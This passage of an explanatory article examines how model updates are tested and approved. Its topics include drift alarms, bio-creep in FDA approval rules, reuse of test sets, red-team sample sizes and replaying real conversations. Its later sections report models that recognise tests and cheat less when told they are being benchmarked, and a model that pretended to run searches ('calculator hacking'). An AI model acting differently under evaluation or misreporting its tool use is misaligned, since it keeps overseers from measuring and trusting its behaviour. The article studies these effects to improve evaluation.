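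These figures come from an unrealistic setting in which the adapter received all 96 true values immediately after each forecast. With a realistic delay of 96 steps, the full system broke down in only two of 450 runs. On the weather data, it still did worse than the adapter without an alarm in all 20 random repetitions for each model.

The immediate-feedback setting also violates predictability, because the adapter has already trained on 95 of the 96 values it must forecast next. This leak explains much of the adapter's apparent value. With immediate feedback, it beat the frozen model in 12 of 15 combinations of model and stream. The adapter that the alarm was protecting should not have been running, because under two realistic kinds of feedback it did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons, with a median error 34% higher under one and 60% higher under the other.

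Another group's adapter, ORCA, improved the forecasts on all four streams other than weather, so the poor result does not apply to adaptation in general. But ORCA's errors also set off the textbook test in all 45 runs, so an adapter can improve forecasts and still produce scores that violate the assumption.

The adapter also caused the opposite failure by hiding real changes. When the researchers introduced a sustained change, the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal. A detector similar to the Shiryaev–Roberts rule found the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when run on the frozen model's errors, but in none when run on the adapter's. The frozen model's scores were still 14 to 17 times their usual level after 2,000 steps. The lack of an alarm may be acceptable if the adapter has corrected for the change, but an operator who wants to know that the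 world has changed will not learn it from the corrected errors.

### Three repairs and what supports them

*Spacing the scores* so that their labels do not overlap provably preserves the usual limit on false alarms if the scorer knows the true values and the noise is independent, because the remaining scores are then independent. The proof does not cover a learning adapter, because what it learned from every earlier label affects its latest score. It also does not cover real errors that are dependent even when their labels do not overlap.

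For those cases there are only observations. When the live alarm used every 96th score, it went off in 10 or 11 rather than all 45 of the uncorrupted runs, depending on the feedback. Most of the fall in the number of alarms came from looking less often, because the alarm rate per thousand scores fell only from 3.5 to 2.0 with immediate feedback and from 4.0 to 3.3 with delayed feedback. On hourly data, using every 96th score means the alarm gets a new score only every four days.

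*Keeping the frozen model as a reference* makes sustained changes visible, as the detector showed. A live version that used spaced scores eventually found the change in 43 of 45 runs, but also raised alarms in eight of the 45 matching runs without a change. Its guarantee on the average time between false alarms does not apply to dependent errors. How to respond to an alarm is also unsettled, because pausing the adapter protects it from corrupted labels but also stops it from learning a genuine change.

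The frozen model can also limit the damage without any alarm. Han and colleagues averaged its forecast with the adapter's, giving more weight to whichever had made smaller errors so far. A standard result for such mixtures, which does not assume exchangeability, bounds how much their total loss can exceed that of the better forecaster, as long as the frozen model's errors stay within a set range. With delayed feedback, the mixture's error was within 0.3% of the frozen model's at the median and 17.7% above it at worst. But the bound applies to loss measured on the labels the system receives, so it does not protect against corrupted labels. When the researchers shifted a block of labels, the mixture lost 2.7 times as much as the adapter normally gained.

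*Limiting each response* has only experimental support. A capped version removed the reset and did not let a new alarm extend the 50-step period of faster learning. It broke down in one of 450 runs with immediate feedback. In 36 immediate-feedback runs that the researchers selected because the adapter had a gain to protect, the capped version kept 96% of the adapter's usual gain when 5% of the label sets were wildly wrong, while the adapter without an alarm ended up worse than the frozen model. When the wrong labels persisted instead of appearing at isolated steps, the capped version lost several times the usual gain.

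An operator who mainly wants to know whether adaptation does harm can use a test that does not assume exchangeability. The operator caps both systems' losses at 1 and, for every 96th forecast, records the adapter's loss minus the frozen model's. Each difference is known before the next recorded forecast begins, so if updates are predictable, the earlier martingale bounds limit the average harm done so far, however dependent the errors are. The full-length runs in this study each cover about nine months or more, but would supply only 134 to 542 such differences. At 95% confidence and one date fixed in advance, the Azuma–Hoeffding margin would therefore be between 0.11 and 0.21, where the largest possible loss is 1.

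## Testing and approving successive versions

An alarm goes off only after users have been harmed, so many developers update their models in discrete versions and test each one before it replaces the last. The hospital needs such tests too, because it cannot use its log of past versions to bound the risk of the next one. But a model can still get steadily worse over a series of versions, even if every test is sound.

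### How small losses add up

No finite test can show that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so testers set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest decline they will accept. Drug researchers use the same kind of test, which can lead to *bio-creep*, where approved drugs slowly get worse because each new one only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same effect in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They consider the risk greater there because updates are quick and easy.

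Suppose the hospital's first version fails on 3.0% of released answers, the margin is 0.5 points, and each weekly version fails 0.4 points more often than the one before. If the hospital compared each version with the previous one, it would approve every version, even if it knew every failure rate exactly. The fifth update would reach the 5% cap, the sixth would exceed it, and after 52 updates the failure rate would be 23.8%. If the hospital compared each version with the first one instead, it would approve the first update, at 3.4%, and reject the second, at 3.8%.

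The hospital has to estimate these rates, and a narrow margin requires a lot of data. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of approving a version exactly as good as the old one, and at most a 5% chance of approving one half a point worse. It would need about 14,400 checked answers from each version, or 72 weeks of released answers. If both versions answered the same questions and their results differed on only 2% of them, about 4,900 questions would be enough. With 200 separate answers from each version, the margin would have to be about 4 points, which is far too wide for a contract with a 5% cap. Operators with little data are therefore tempted to set wide margins, which allow faster creep.

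### Which version to compare with

Feng and colleagues simulated several rules for approving new versions of a diagnostic program. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. To pass, a new version had to be better than the reference version on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. One rule used the first version as the reference, and another used the current version. A stricter rule required each new version to pass against every version approved so far, and kept the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 periods to at most 0.2.

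In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next, so two approvals in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the developer refitted the same model to a growing data set. The table gives averages over 50 runs.

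| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, proposals that slowly get worse | Average sensitivity, proposals that rise and fall | Average sensitivity, proposals that improve with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 76.6% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 79.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
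| Approve everything | No better than chance | 76.2% | 92.2% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the current version let through about nine harmful updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented that, but it protects only the starting level. When the proposals rose and fell in quality, this method approved about 42 updates and let the program lose much of what it had gained. The strict rule did well in both cases, but progress was slower when nearly every update was an improvement.

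All these results assume that the population stays the same. In another simulation, each version's accuracy rose and fell over time, so the better of two versions could later become the worse one. The strict rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating, because it approved bad versions while they looked good. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using such a rule. They also suggest that human experts review the whole program every couple of years, since no automatic rule can limit errors forever without blocking many good updates.

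### One test set for many versions

The rules that limit errors in these simulations test each version only on data collected after the developer proposed it, which keeps the testing predictable. However, labelled medical data are expensive, so reusing one test set is tempting. The first version is independent of the test cases, but if the developer designs the second after learning how the first one did, the second depends on those cases through that result. The test cases are then no longer new given the history, and the average loss on them no longer measures the second version's risk.

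Even very little feedback from a test can make later scores on it misleading. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 100 models that guess at random. The tester reveals only whether each model scored above 50%. The developer keeps those that did, reverses the answers of the rest, and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined model will get about 60% of the test questions right, but only about 50% of new ones.

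In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), some of them from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), correct for this by counting every version the developer might have built. The tester reveals only whether each version passes, so there are two possible second versions, one for each verdict, four possible third versions, and so on. Ten rounds allow 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible versions. The developer will build only ten of them, but which ten depends only on the verdicts, so the tester can treat all 1,023 as fixed in advance.

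The simplest correction divides the allowed error equally among all possible sequences of earlier verdicts. If the chance of approving any unacceptable version in ten rounds must be at most 5%, a version needs a p-value below about 0.00005 to pass. This requires a test set about 3.6 times as large as a single test would need. For 52 weekly versions, the test set must be about 14 times as large, which is still much less data than 52 fresh test sets. Guessing has about a one in seven billion chance of scoring 60% or more, but after 100 earlier verdicts the correction would require a result rarer than one in $10^{31}$, so the random guesser would not pass.

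Feng and colleagues make the correction for repeated testing less strict in two ways. First, when a version passes, its share of the allowed error carries over to later tests. A developer who is sure that every version will pass can assign the full 5% to that outcome and run an ordinary 5% test each time, but after one rejection the test set can't be used to approve further versions. Second, they account for the correlation between the test results of successive versions, which share most of their training data. A correction that ignores this correlation is stricter than necessary. In experiments, the methods kept the rate of false approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier corrections did.

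The correction assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the population the model will serve. A test set collected in January may not represent the patients seen in December, no matter how little the tester reveals about the test data.

### Change control plans

The FDA has traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and has reviewed later changes separately. In 2019 it proposed to approve a manufacturer's list of expected changes and its protocol for checking them, after which the manufacturer could release those changes without further review. Congress gave such arrangements a legal basis in December 2022, under the name *predetermined change control plans*. FDA guidance from December 2024 asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their impact.

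Feng and colleagues observed in 2019 that the original proposal did not specify a design for the approval test. A manufacturer that writes such a protocol has to choose the reference version, the margin, the error rate and how often it may reuse test data. It must also defend the assumptions that the test cases represent the patients the device will serve and that a version that performs better today will still perform better after release, neither of which the protocol can guarantee.

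The second assumption is the one that failed in the simulation with changing accuracy. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, instead assumes that the average loss of any possible version changes by at most a known amount from recent periods to the next. Within that limit, both the updates and the shifts in the data may depend on everything that has happened, including the effects of the model itself. In each period, the operator checks a fresh batch of outcomes and gives a weight to each version proposed so far. The operator can also give weight to withholding the prediction, which carries a fixed penalty. Under this assumption, the expected average loss, including these penalties, never exceeds the penalty for one withheld prediction plus a margin.

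This would suit the hospital's contract. If a withheld answer counts as a loss of 0.05, the expected number of failures is at most 5% of the released answers plus the margin times the total number of questions. With a margin of one percentage point and half the questions answered, expected failures would be at most 7% of released answers. But the hospital would need to know how fast the losses can change, and it can't measure that in advance, just as it can't measure the other limits on drift. The bound also applies to the average over the whole period, so the failure rate could be higher in some weeks. And Feng averages the predictions of the approved versions, which is impossible with written answers.

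### What a clean safety test can prove

Developers of general-purpose AI models also test each version before release, but the failures that worry them most are rare. In a *red-team* test, people or programs try to provoke harmful output, and the best result is that none appears. To infer from that result that the deployed model is safe, one has to assume that the test cases represent those in deployment, that the deployed model is the one tested, and that the model behaves the same whether or not it detects signs that it is being tested.

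Even if all of this is true, the test may be too small to reveal harmful output. If a model gives harmful output on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ independent prompts produce none is $(1-p)^n$. Kaur (2026) applies this formula to common test sets, including the 520-prompt AdvBench, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| True rate of harmful output | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
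|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 test prompts, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of harmful responses is below about 1 in 174. Safety reports often claim that a new version has halved some harm, and a test of this size is much weaker evidence for that claim when the harm is rare. Suppose we think it equally likely that the rate is still 1% and that it has fallen to 0.5%. Seeing no harmful responses lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability falls only to about 44%.

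Real test sets contain less information than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on a few templates. If the prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a test set of 520 prompts provides about as much information as 274 independent ones.

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the campaign would succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. Developers need both success rates to interpret a failure, so Kaur recommends that they also try the attack on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and estimate how often it succeeds against acceptable models. The hundred prompts an expert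 tries in one campaign count as one trial, because each depends on the last.

All these figures apply only to the kind of prompt tested. Without an assumption that links test prompts to real ones, a clean test puts no limit on harm in deployment, because the test may almost never include the prompts that cause harm. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

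### Replaying real conversations

One way to get representative cases is to take them from the previous version's users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of real conversations with the old model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

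When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. On average, the replay was no better than the simplest alternative, which assumes that every rate stays the same as under the previous version, and it was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours that assumption. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the replay was closer for eight of those. It seems most useful when an update changes behaviour noticeably, which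 is also when a forecast matters most.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the conversations were the same, any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay and real use, such as how the tools respond. Those differences explained most of the large errors. With a perfect imitation of real conditions, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold.

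Williams and colleagues thus assume, as any test on old cases must, that the next version's users will behave like the last version's. The replay covers only one reply, so it leaves out how users adapt to the new model, although early trials with longer exchanges did not improve the forecasts much. It will also probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

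Outside researchers have no access to such records. When the team replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. The hospital is in a better position because it has its own questions and an automatic checker. It would only have to keep some recent questions out of the weekly training and test each new version on them.

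### Models that notice the test

Replayed conversations also show fewer signs of being a test than conventional tests do. In the same study, a detector model classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, three measures of test awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their real-world levels.

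A fixed model can treat tests differently from real use only if something in the input, such as exam-style wording, distinguishes them. Test awareness is therefore one way in which test cases can be unrepresentative. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 5% of the rest. If it classifies 96% of test cases and 5% of real cases as tests, it will fail on about 1.2% of test cases and 4.8% of real ones. Adding more test cases of the same kind would only measure the 1.2% more precisely.

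Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models that do not mention a test may still have recognised it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier AISI result in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

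A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for the inference only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with opposite effects depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

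In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) informally tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Safety researchers worry about this kind of effect. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. They may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the added line also hints at what the test measures.

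For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the model's awareness. Comparisons with real traffic, like those at OpenAI, can supply the correction, but only after release and only for behaviour common enough to measure.

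### When the model learns while people use it

Every test so far examines a version that stays fixed until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that models that learn continuously from their users would leave no fixed version to test. A safety test supports a claim about the deployed model because the tested and deployed models are the same. If the model changes with every conversation, the test report soon describes a model no longer in use, and no new release prompts another test.

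Ordinary use can also cause this change, without any attack. Suppose a coding assistant refuses a request, and the user replies that the work is a legitimate security test. Most users who say this are telling the truth, so a model that learns from user satisfaction will gradually refuse less, and the original test of its refusals will no longer apply. But a model that is constantly retested could learn from the tests how to pass them. The Initiative concedes that continual learning is not yet used at scale in the most advanced models and may not be for some time. Even Cursor's coding model, which is updated as often as every five hours, stays fixed between releases.

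The best reply is to certify the procedure that produces the versions, as Feng's bound from 2020 does. The bound covers whatever the approval procedure deploys, even if the developer reacts to all past data and the model influences its own future cases. Each proposed version must be locked while the operator evaluates it, but a developer can meet that condition by letting a copy of the model learn and releasing locked snapshots of it. The Initiative makes similar suggestions, including a limit on how far a model may move from its tested state, an automatic retest when it goes further, and logs of what the model has learned.

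This reply is convincing for failures like the hospital's, which are fairly common and quickly found by a checker. It doesn't apply to harms such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon. Such harms are too rare to supply a stream of checked outcomes, and a bound on the average loss is inadequate when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Each snapshot would then need its own test. Kaur calculates that detecting a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% probability takes about 30,000 prompts. A developer with a release every five hours would therefore need more than 50 million prompts a year. For harms of this kind, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it more promising to check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind the model's refusals are still intact, though it acknowledges that mature methods for tracking them through learning do not exist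 yet.
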